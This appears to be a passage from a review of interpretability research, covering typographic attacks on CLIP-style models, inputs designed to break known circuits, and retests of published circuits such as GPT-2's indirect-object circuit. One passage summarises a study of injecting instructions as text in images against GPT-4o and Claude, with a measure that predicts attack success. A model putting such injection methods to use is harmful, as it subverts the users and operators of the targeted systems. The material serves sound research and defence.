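The same approach worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off the heads restored up to 19. Accuracy on images without misleading text also rose in three of four datasets.

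A defense can also work without knowledge of which heads carry text. Defense-Prefix, for example, adds a learned token to the text captions. In the large OpenCLIP model, switching off heads did better than Defense-Prefix on two sets of real attacks (71.0% against 62.2%, and 76.4% against 71.8%), but Defense-Prefix did much better on the third (82.8% against 60.6%). The experiments with the heads are therefore good evidence about how written text reaches CLIP's output, but they don't show that a defense needs this information.

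Hufe and colleagues point out that the mechanism also implies a limit. Their change keeps written text out of only the class token, but many larger vision-language models also use the tokens for individual image patches. The text could still reach those models through the patch tokens, so the defense may not help.

### Handwritten notes and larger models

Models such as LLaVA pass the output of an image network to a language model, which answers questions about the image. LLaVA's image network is one of OpenAI's CLIP models. If the vulnerability comes from CLIP, LLaVA should share it.

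In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photos of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". For comparison, they made a second version of each photo with the writing covered up. They asked each model to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. The table compares the CLIP model inside LLaVA with several models that can answer questions in words.

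| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
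| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The smaller LLaVA models share CLIP's weakness, as expected, but the largest one gets 84.9% right with the same image network, which gets only 33.9% on its own. The image network's output must therefore contain enough information to identify the object, and a stronger language model can make better use of it. This supports part of the objection about the apple, since CLIP can represent the object correctly even when it picks the written word. It also means that nobody could have forecast LLaVA's accuracy from the image network alone. Model size is not a reliable guide either, because the 13B version did no better than the 7B version.

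However, Westerhoff and colleagues gave every model the same two options, so a forced choice can't by itself explain why some models did much better than others. One CLIP architecture scored from 68% to 92% depending on its training dataset. The prompt for the question-answering models also asked which entity the image depicts, so "taxi" is clearly a wrong answer for a photo of a clock.

Attackers can also use text in an image to give a model instructions. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) tests such attacks on four vision-language models, including GPT-4o and a version of Claude, with twelve font sizes and ten kinds of image distortion. The researchers used a separate model to measure the distance between each image and the text it contained. Cisco, where they work, describes this measure as an easily computed signal of whether a model will read the image as the intended text.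 Attacks succeeded more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. For the models in the study, though, a forecaster could rank attacks fairly well without examining the target model's neurons or attention heads.

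## Text designed to break a known language-model circuit

A researcher who understands one of a language model's circuits can try to write a passage that the circuit will get wrong. These passages help test whether the circuit follows the correct rule or a shortcut. The two can agree on nearly all ordinary text, so the researcher needs an input on which they give different answers, and knowledge of the circuit suggests what that input should be.

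### Phrases that one attention head can't separate

The simplest examples are the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in one-layer models without MLPs. In a skip-trigram, an attention head links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. The name reflects that any amount of text can separate the earlier token from the other two. In "keep the deadline in mind", a head can attend from "in" to "keep" and make "mind" more likely. The same head can make "bay" more likely in "keep the wolves at bay" by attending from "at" to "keep".

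A head that does both must also promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because it calculates where to attend separately from what to copy. How much it attends to "keep" depends on the current token, but what it then adds to the logits depends only on "keep". If $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ a possible next one, the head changes the logit of $c$ by:

$$\Delta_c = A(a,b)\,V(a,c)$$

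Here $A$ is the attention weight and $V$ is the change full attention would produce. Neither factor contains both $b$ and $c$, so the head can't treat "in bay" as a special case. Suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Suppose also that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 5 to the logit of "bay".

| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
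|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| "at" | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Training could remove the 2.5 for "in bay" only by reducing either the 0.5 or the 5 to zero. Zeroing the 0.5 would also remove the boost for "in mind", and zeroing the 5 would also remove the boost for "at bay". Other words in the text compete with "keep" for attention, but that only shrinks both numbers in a row by the same factor.

The argument is certain for a single head but not for the whole model. A second head could cancel the mistake. The current token also affects the prediction without going through any head, and this can make "bay" very unlikely after "in". Adding 2.5 to the logit for "bay" makes it about 12 times as probable relative to words the head doesn't affect. A probability of 1 in 100,000 would rise to only about 1 in 8,000, which a reader of the model's output would probably never notice.

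Elhage and colleagues found errors like this by looking through the largest entries in the models' weights. They describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked but say that such errors are very common. They suspect that the arrangement helps the model overall despite the errors, since one head can serve several phrases. They left open how much the errors harm performance and whether larger models make them too. They did not test the errors on text. An easy test would compare the probability of "bay" after "in" in passages with and without an earlier "keep".

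### Counting brackets by taking an average

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested their predictions on text. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. They isolated the circuit for each task by having a program search for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The same method found circuits about 16 times larger in dense models (ordinary models, with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted text equally well.

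One task was to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A flat list needs one, while a nested list, whose items are themselves lists, needs two after its last item. The sparse model uses a cruder method than a correct program, which would track how many brackets are open. Each opening bracket produces a signal, and a head in an early layer averages that signal by spreading its attention evenly over all the text so far. A head in a later layer promotes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

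The threshold comes from an attention sink, where a head can put its attention when nothing else scores highly. In this model the sink is a learned constant that competes with the text for attention. The head gives the text about 2% of its attention if the text's total score is 4 below the sink's, and about 98% if it is 4 above. A fairly small change in the average can therefore switch the answer.

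Both predicted errors follow from using an average in place of a count. The table below uses an illustrative threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |
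| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |

In the third row, the stray bracket is in a code comment outside the list, but the averaging head gives it the same weight as any other bracket. In the fourth row, the list has as many opening brackets as the short nested list, but the head averages over four times as many tokens, so each bracket contributes less.

Gao and colleagues observed both errors. A comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model end a flat list with two closing brackets, and long nested lists made it predict only one. This second error, the dilution error, occurred in both the complete model and the isolated circuit, and it varied with the strength of the averaged signal. It also occurred in dense models of similar ability.

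The complete model's error matters because researchers have questioned whether the isolated circuits are real. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the search can return circuits that the original model doesn't really use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness. They also simplified the bracket circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. If the averaging circuit were an artifact of the search, though, the complete model would be unlikely to make the mistakes that averaging implies.

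Someone could have guessed that long lists would cause trouble without seeing the circuit, since models often do worse on longer inputs. The averaging account makes two more specific predictions. First, the model should still close long flat lists correctly, because dilution lowers the average and a low average gives the right answer for a flat list. Second, the two attacks should cancel out. With the threshold at 0.15, adding a 10-token comment that includes eight stray opening brackets would raise the long nested list's average from 2/40 to 10/50, or 0.20, and the model should go back to two closing brackets. A general weakness on long or messy text would not easily explain this recovery.

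The result for dense models shows that the error isn't peculiar to sparse training, but it is weaker evidence that dense models count brackets the same way sparse models do. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to struggle with the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random seeds. So the two kinds of model would probably share some errors even if their circuits differed. Tracing the circuit in the dense models would settle the question, but that is much harder than in sparse models, which is why the researchers trained sparse ones.

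### A string that disrupts line breaks

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Many documents in its training data have lines of limited width, and the model learned to predict where each line should end. To do this it needs to count characters, although it receives text as tokens with no indication of how long each one is.

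In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with the space, so the model should start a new line first. If the element were tin, the word would fit, bringing the line to 46 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in its activations. Several attention heads together compute this count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Near the end of the model, the remaining room and the length of the next word together determine whether the model breaks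 the line. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represents the count with its average value for a different count, the model's line-break prediction changed.

They then looked for text that would interfere with the count by examining where the heads that matter most for counting attend in a wider range of documents. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@". This string appears in git diffs, which are records of changes to code. It marks off a header that can share a line with the code, so it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than the line break. The string has no such role in ordinary prose, but if the heads attend to it anyway, it should disrupt the model's estimate of line length.

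The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length. The heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@", as predicted, and the model no longer correctly predicted a line break.

Any strange string in the middle of a sentence might have had this effect, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 different two-character strings in the same positions. Half of them repeated one character (e.g. "@@"). The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79 in the original passage. Most of the strings changed this only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. Repeated characters were not clearly more disruptive than pairs of different ones. A few strings disrupted the prediction much more, and most of those seemed to come from code or act as delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads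 also tended to have a larger effect on the prediction.

This control rules out the idea that all odd insertions are equally harmful. It is harder to exclude the possibility that strings from code lead the model to stop treating the text as prose with lines of fixed width. The model would then be less likely to predict a line break even if it counted perfectly, and the distraction of the heads might be only a side effect. A more direct test would leave "@@" in the passage but restore the heads' original attention. If the correct prediction came back, the distraction would be the cause.

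A second experiment counts somewhat against the idea that the model expects different line breaks in code. When the researchers asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter, a question that involves no line breaking, inserting "@@" into one of them also changed the answer. The effect didn't depend on the order of the options. It disappeared when the text after the "@@" was longer than the other option, as it should if the model measures length from the "@@" onward.

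### Carries that start too far away

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. This is ordinary addition, unlike the modular addition in the grokking experiments. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must compute whether a carry will come from the right before it writes the digits there.

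The researchers concluded that the model works out each middle digit of the answer from only three columns. One head adds the two digits in the column itself. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9, and so would pass on a carry it receives. A third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. They also concluded that an MLP then combines the results, but they didn't confirm this by experiment.

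This procedure gets 45 + 55 = 100 right. The tens column adds up to 9 and the units column produces a carry, so the hundreds digit should be 1. But the procedure fails on 445 + 555 = 1000. The hundreds and tens columns both add up to 9, and the carry starts in the units column, which is one column too far to the right for any of the three heads to cover. If the model follows this procedure, it will write 0 instead of 1 for the thousands digit.

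Quirke and Barez found that the model did well on sums like the first and badly on sums like the second. They trained another model with a different random seed and optimization algorithm and a slightly different answer format, and it had the same weakness.

According to the paper's introduction, the researchers predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. The order is less clear in the rest of the paper, which reports unusually noisy training curves for these sums before presenting the finished procedure. The researchers also added sums with long carries to the training data because such sums are rare, so they knew early on that these cases needed special attention. At best, this was a test guided by what they already knew, and parts of it may be an after-the-fact explanation.

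Later experiments provide better evidence for the account. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that adding more examples of long carries made training faster but didn't lower the final loss, which suggests that the model didn't fail only because such examples are rare. Giving the one-layer model more heads didn't help either, but adding a second layer did, as long as the model kept three heads per layer. Of the 46 models they trained for addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions.

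When a column adds up to 9, the accurate models treat its carry as uncertain until they have information from the columns to its right. In 445 + 555, the tens and hundreds columns both add up to 9, but the units column produces a carry. That lets the model resolve the tens column and then the hundreds column, which gives the correct 1 in the thousands place. As with induction heads, the task becomes much easier once one part of the network can use another part's result.

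The two papers agree on which sums the one-layer model gets wrong but not on what it writes instead. For 555 + 446 = 1001, the procedure from 2023 gives 0001, with only the first digit wrong. Quirke and colleagues later gave the model's answer as 0901. That answer fits a simpler procedure, in which each digit includes a carry only from the column immediately to its right. But the simpler procedure would also get 45 + 55 wrong, and the 2023 model could do such sums. A list of the model's actual answers to a few hundred of these sums would be a good way to choose between the two procedures, because an account of the mechanism should predict the exact wrong answer.

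People can also predict trouble with long carries without looking inside a model. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) examined models' answers to addition problems with longer numbers than those in their training data. Almost all the failures came from sums with at least three carries, at least two of them in a row, and the errors were concentrated in the first two digits. A forecaster who knew this pattern would also have expected 445 + 555 to be difficult for a one-layer model. The internal account adds a reason why a second layer should help when more training data doesn't.

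### Specificity, controls and transfer

None of these predictions was on record before the test, so each is graded as a guided test or lower. They differ more in how precisely they describe the error, what the researchers compared it with, and whether it appeared elsewhere.

| Account | What it specifies | Comparison | Where else the error appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-trigrams (Elhage and colleagues) | The wrong phrases that a head promotes | No test on text | Many heads in one-layer models |
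| Bracket counting (Gao and colleagues) | The wrong number of closing brackets, and the conditions that cause it | Strength of the averaged signal | Dense models of similar ability, for long lists |
| Line breaks (Gurnee and colleagues) | A string that should disturb the count | 180 other two-character strings | Direct questions about length, in the same model |
| Addition (Quirke and Barez) | The sums that fail, and in principle the wrong digits | Sums with shorter carries | A second one-layer model |

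The bracket account is the most useful of the four for making further predictions, because it specifies a quantity that researchers can calculate for any new piece of code. They could try to work out from the trained weights how long a nested list must be before the model should start to fail, and record that number before testing it. The "@@" prediction is less precise, since it doesn't give the size of the error in the character count. But it is the hardest to make without examining the model's internals, because few people would think to test whether "@@" disrupts line breaking, while long lists and long carries are obvious things to try.

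The researchers found "@@" by searching real documents for places where the counting heads behaved unusually, much as automated attacks on ImageNet classifiers search for image patches. They predicted that a string that distracts the heads in code would also disrupt line breaks in prose, and the comparison with 180 other strings tests this directly. The other accounts would benefit from similar controls. For the bracket circuit, a comment of the same length without an opening bracket would show whether the effect comes from the bracket or from the presence of any odd comment. For addition, a sum with several separate carries would show whether errors come from chains of carries or just from the number of carries.

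In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used attention sinks to explain why models fail when asked to repeat a word many times. They then used this explanation to find sequences without exact repetition that cause similar failures.

The weakest point of most of these accounts is transfer to stronger models. Many published circuits come from older or smaller models, such as GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects, and a mistake that one model makes may disappear in the next. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they consider it infeasible to interpret the strongest models fully in this way. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their circuits carry over to large language models, which seem to add numbers differently.

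Evidence from addition suggests that even the pattern of errors can change. In the one-layer model, a carry fails when it has to travel too far, so the same sums should go wrong every time. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) instead treats models' errors on what it calls close carries as independent, with the same probability at each carry, and this often matches the observed number of correct carries before the first mistake. Its test problems are typically 75 digits long, and about one column in five produces a close carry. A model that gets each of those 15 carries wrong 5% of the time has a 46% chance of getting them all right. For models that fit this pattern, the error rate per carry, estimated from past answers, predicts where the first error will fall about as well as is possible without knowing why individual carries fail.

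## Published circuits retested on new inputs and by other teams

Researchers who find a circuit usually test it on inputs similar to those they used to find it. When another team gets an unexpected result on different inputs, the error may be in the proposed mechanism, in the short, commonly repeated summary of it, or in the new test.

### The indirect-object circuit

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The model dates from 2019 and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads, which they summarized as a three-step algorithm:

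1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and record that the name is a repeat. Induction heads add to this record, though here their output helps locate the earlier name. At the end of the prompt, "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use this record to make the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

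The S-inhibition heads' output mostly encodes a position. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged about 3.55. When they altered the heads' output to indicate the wrong position, the difference fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. When they kept the position and switched the name, the difference fell only to 1.77.

The model ranked "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, perhaps because it also counts an answer as wrong when a third word ranks first.

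To test the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did worse on a test of completeness, which measures how similarly the circuit and the full model respond when both lose the same heads. For some sets of heads found by a search, their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. Such tests are difficult partly because backup heads take over when others are missing.

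### Repeating both names

The algorithm's second step should fail when both names appear twice, because it removes both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

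This was a guided test with a good control, and the effect went in the expected direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. But taken literally, the algorithm leaves no basis for choosing between the names, so the model should have been wrong about half the time. The model was still right in more than three quarters of cases.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the full model and the isolated circuit on such prompts. They wrote 200 prompts that repeat the name by adding "Mary was happy", and 200 that mention it a third time by also adding "Mary sat on a bench". They designed both kinds so that a circuit following the three steps could not solve them. The table gives the average logit differences, where positive numbers favor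 "Mary".

| Prompt | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary named once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Mary named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Mary named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

Nainani and colleagues report that the full model still predicts the right name about 89% of the time when both names appear twice. That figure matches the average logit difference converted into a probability ($e^{2.118}$ gives odds of about 8.3 to 1), so it is probably not a count of correct answers. Wang and colleagues got a logit difference of only 1.23 on very similar passages, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the wording.

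The isolated circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, and repeating "Mary" in the new prompts barely reduced its performance. In the original prompts, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at that position, and the evaluation replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. In the new prompts, the second "Mary" should also trigger a duplicate signal, but the averaging removes it. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive only the signal about "John", and without the competing signal the circuit gets the right answer.

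The attention patterns support this explanation. One S-inhibition head in layer 8 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model. In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much. When Nainani and colleagues restored 10 connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.722 to 1.621, about 77% of the full model's. For the prompts with three mentions, restoring 20 connections lowered it from 3.174 to 0.974, or 79% of the full model's. They chose these connections partly because restoring them brought the circuit close to the model, so the match is less impressive than a correct forecast would be. But they also searched for important heads from scratch on the new prompts and found the same 26.

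The mechanism held up well, but the summary and the test were both flawed. The heads make each repeated name a less likely answer, by an amount that depends on the prompt, but they don't rule out every repeated name. Two S-inhibition heads in layer 7 favor the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually prefers "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues link this to a head in layer 2 that attends mostly to whichever name appeared first, but they leave the full explanation to later work.

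A forecaster who ignored the model's internals could have used a simpler rule: the model answers with whichever name isn't the subject of the last clause. This rule correctly gives "Mary" in all three kinds of prompt, so it predicts the model's answer better than the three-step algorithm does. But it doesn't explain why the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks as the name is repeated, which the duplicate-token heads do explain.

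### What a faithfulness score measures

The 87% from 2022 depends on several measurement choices that could reasonably have been different. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the measurement on the original kind of prompt while varying these choices. They intervened on either whole heads or single connections between heads, replaced activations with either averages or activations from one other prompt, and did this either at every token or only at the tokens specified in the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

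Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at particular tokens. Replacing all other connections, token by token, therefore matches their hypothesis most closely. This test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit typically gave the right name a bigger advantage than the full model did.

The scores also vary widely between prompts. If the logit difference in favor of "Mary" is only 0.01 in the full model but 3 in the circuit, the score for that prompt is 30,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before computing a percentage, which hides these outliers. Averaging the percentages for each prompt instead gives a much higher score from the same data.

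Miller and colleagues argue that more than one method of replacing activations can be correct, using tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program so that the true algorithm is known. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This connection looks unnecessary when researchers swap in activations from another input, because the position information stays intact, but it looks essential when they set the activations to zero, which destroys that information. Both results are right, but the methods test different things. A claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" is therefore incomplete unless it states what the researchers substituted for everything outside the circuit.

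An AI agent that "finds" this circuit again may only be repeating its training data, so its agreement with the 2022 paper would be weak evidence that the paper is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and lists some of the heads by number, citing published work and tutorials. (The answer credits the research to Anthropic, though the lead authors were at Redwood Research.)

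### Two accounts of the same small networks

The disagreement about group multiplication is a cleaner test case because two teams studied the same task with the same architecture and reached different conclusions. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The best-studied example here is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A network with a single hidden layer receives one of only 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and must output the result of combining them.

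Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices matches combining rearrangements. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to:

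$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. The cosines in the modular addition networks are a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The evidence for the account looked strong. In the main network, patterns from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the 120 logits, and keeping only those patterns lowered the loss by 70%. Ablating the parts that were essential according to the account ruined performance.

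Chughtai and colleagues reported another failed expectation. They had thought networks would tend to learn simple representations, with matrices no larger than 4 by 4, and that which of the two 4-by-4 representations a network learned would be arbitrary. Across 50 training runs, networks often learned larger representations, and they learned one of the 4-by-4 representations clearly more often than the other.

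In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that a neuron's input from each rearrangement took only a few distinct values and was constant across a coset, a pattern the matrix account doesn't predict. A coset is a family of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to the fifth place.

Suppose a neuron checks whether doing $b$ and then $a$ moves an object from place 1 to place 5. If $b$ moves the object from place 1 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 respectively. It also receives an input from $a$, which is the negative of the number for the place that $a$ sends to place 5. For example, if $b$ moves the object to place 2 and $a$ moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, the inputs are 2 and −2. The two inputs sum to zero exactly when the combined move takes the object from place 1 to place 5. A nonzero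 sum means it doesn't, so many such neurons together can rule out every wrong answer without multiplying any matrices.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. If only cancellation matters, flipping the sign of both inputs should leave accuracy unchanged, while flipping one should ruin it. Accuracy was 100% with both flipped and 0% with one flipped. A standard neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so it misses half of the "no" cases. The researchers therefore replaced the neurons' response with the absolute value of the input, and the loss fell far below that of the original networks. The matrix account does not easily explain this improvement. The researchers also couldn't find the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, except for the simplest representation, where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1.

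But passing these tests turned out to be weak evidence for the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Most circuit studies don't include a control like this, which shows how likely a test is to succeed when the explanation is wrong.

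### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues then used a different standard, that a full explanation of a network should let someone prove something about its accuracy with less work than trying every question. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to build an idealized network and calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network. The program also calculates the most the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than that limit, so the share of such questions is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

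Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks trained on $S_5$, all of which were perfectly accurate. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The matrix account left the crucial multiplication step unexplained and gave no useful guarantee either.

Their own account combines the two. The neurons use representations, as Chughtai and colleagues thought, but each representation acts on a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, which also produces the cosets. (According to the paper's contribution statement, Jacob Drori predicted this structure during the project.) Using this account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every question.

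It also explains why the expectation failed in 2023. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the favored 4-by-4 representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues had only 128 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of these sets matches how often networks learned them. The frequencies were already published, so this explanation came after the fact, but it is a good one because the set sizes come from mathematics and couldn't be adjusted to fit.

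For about half the networks, the new account guaranteed little or nothing. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks did depart from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs, so the method had correctly exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding. A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an account than a high guarantee is in its favor, because whoever translates the verbal explanation into a program may do it too pessimistically. Wu and colleagues say this may have happened to the coset account.

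Both earlier teams had described properties of the neurons correctly, but they wrongly summarized those properties as a complete algorithm. Their ablations and interventions weren't demanding enough to reveal what was missing.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research proposed another way to make explanations testable in *Causal scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022. An explanation usually implies that some activations are interchangeable. In the simple account of induction heads, the key at "Lovelace" in "Ada Lovelace" matters only because it records that the previous token was "Ada". If so, it should be possible to replace that key with one from an unrelated text, as long as the previous token there was also "Ada". Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that an explanation permits at once and measures how much the loss rises:

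$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the permitted swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the swaps ignore the explanation. Ablation mostly tests whether a part matters, while causal scrubbing also tests whether the explanation has left out anything the part uses.

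The researchers applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer model without MLPs, the kind of model where the induction mechanism is supposed to be clearest. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that a simple account close to the one Olsson and colleagues gave in 2022 recovered only 35% of the loss, while a more general version recovered 89%. According to a reader's summary, *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the main changes were to let the heads compare runs of three tokens instead of single ones and to change what their queries and values may depend on.

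The mechanism was real, but the summary "find the last time this token appeared and copy what came next" leaves out much of what the heads use. The researchers reached 89% by revising the account after seeing where it failed, so that number measures how well the final version fits and isn't a successful forecast. The 35% is closer to a real test, since the simple account existed before the test. According to the reader's summary, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood said the causal scrubbing work contributed to the organization's later decision to abandon some of its interpretability research.

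The percentage of loss recovered can also make an explanation look better than it is. The Redwood team studied a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, and one of the team's explanations recovered 72% of the loss. The scrubbed model still had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.573 a model would score by always giving the same probability. The 72% is measured from a baseline loss above 4, which is that high because the original network is very confident and random swaps make it confidently wrong.

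### Interpretability illusions

A flawed test can also make a wrong explanation look right. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), describes a case. Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for what they share. The team did this for the same neurons with several collections of text. Within one collection, a neuron's top sentences often seemed to express a single clear idea, but in another collection the same neuron seemed to stand for a different one.

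They traced this partly to the collections, which each cover only a narrow slice of English. The sentences that score highest in a narrow collection tend to resemble one another, so they look like a concept even when the neuron responds to something more complicated. The effect also appeared for combinations of neurons. In these cases the label is wrong, and the test that produced it can't reveal the error because it uses only the original collection. An easy check would be to use the label to predict the neuron's top sentences in a second collection.

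Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a subtler problem with activation patching. Their paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, published in 2024, concerns patches that change the activations along only one direction. If such a patch makes the model behave as though the input had changed, it is natural to conclude that the direction carries the relevant information. A network with three hidden numbers shows why this can be false:

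$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input $x$, and all the information travels through $h_3$. $h_1$ also contains $x$ but does not affect the output. $h_2$ can affect the output, but without patching it is always zero. Patching the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the $x = 5$ run, even though the patched direction excludes $h_3$.

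Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake either. Removing everything along the same direction makes the output 0 for every input. For example, (1, 0, 1) becomes (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives 0. The mistake becomes visible only when someone patches the first two numbers separately and finds that neither has any effect.

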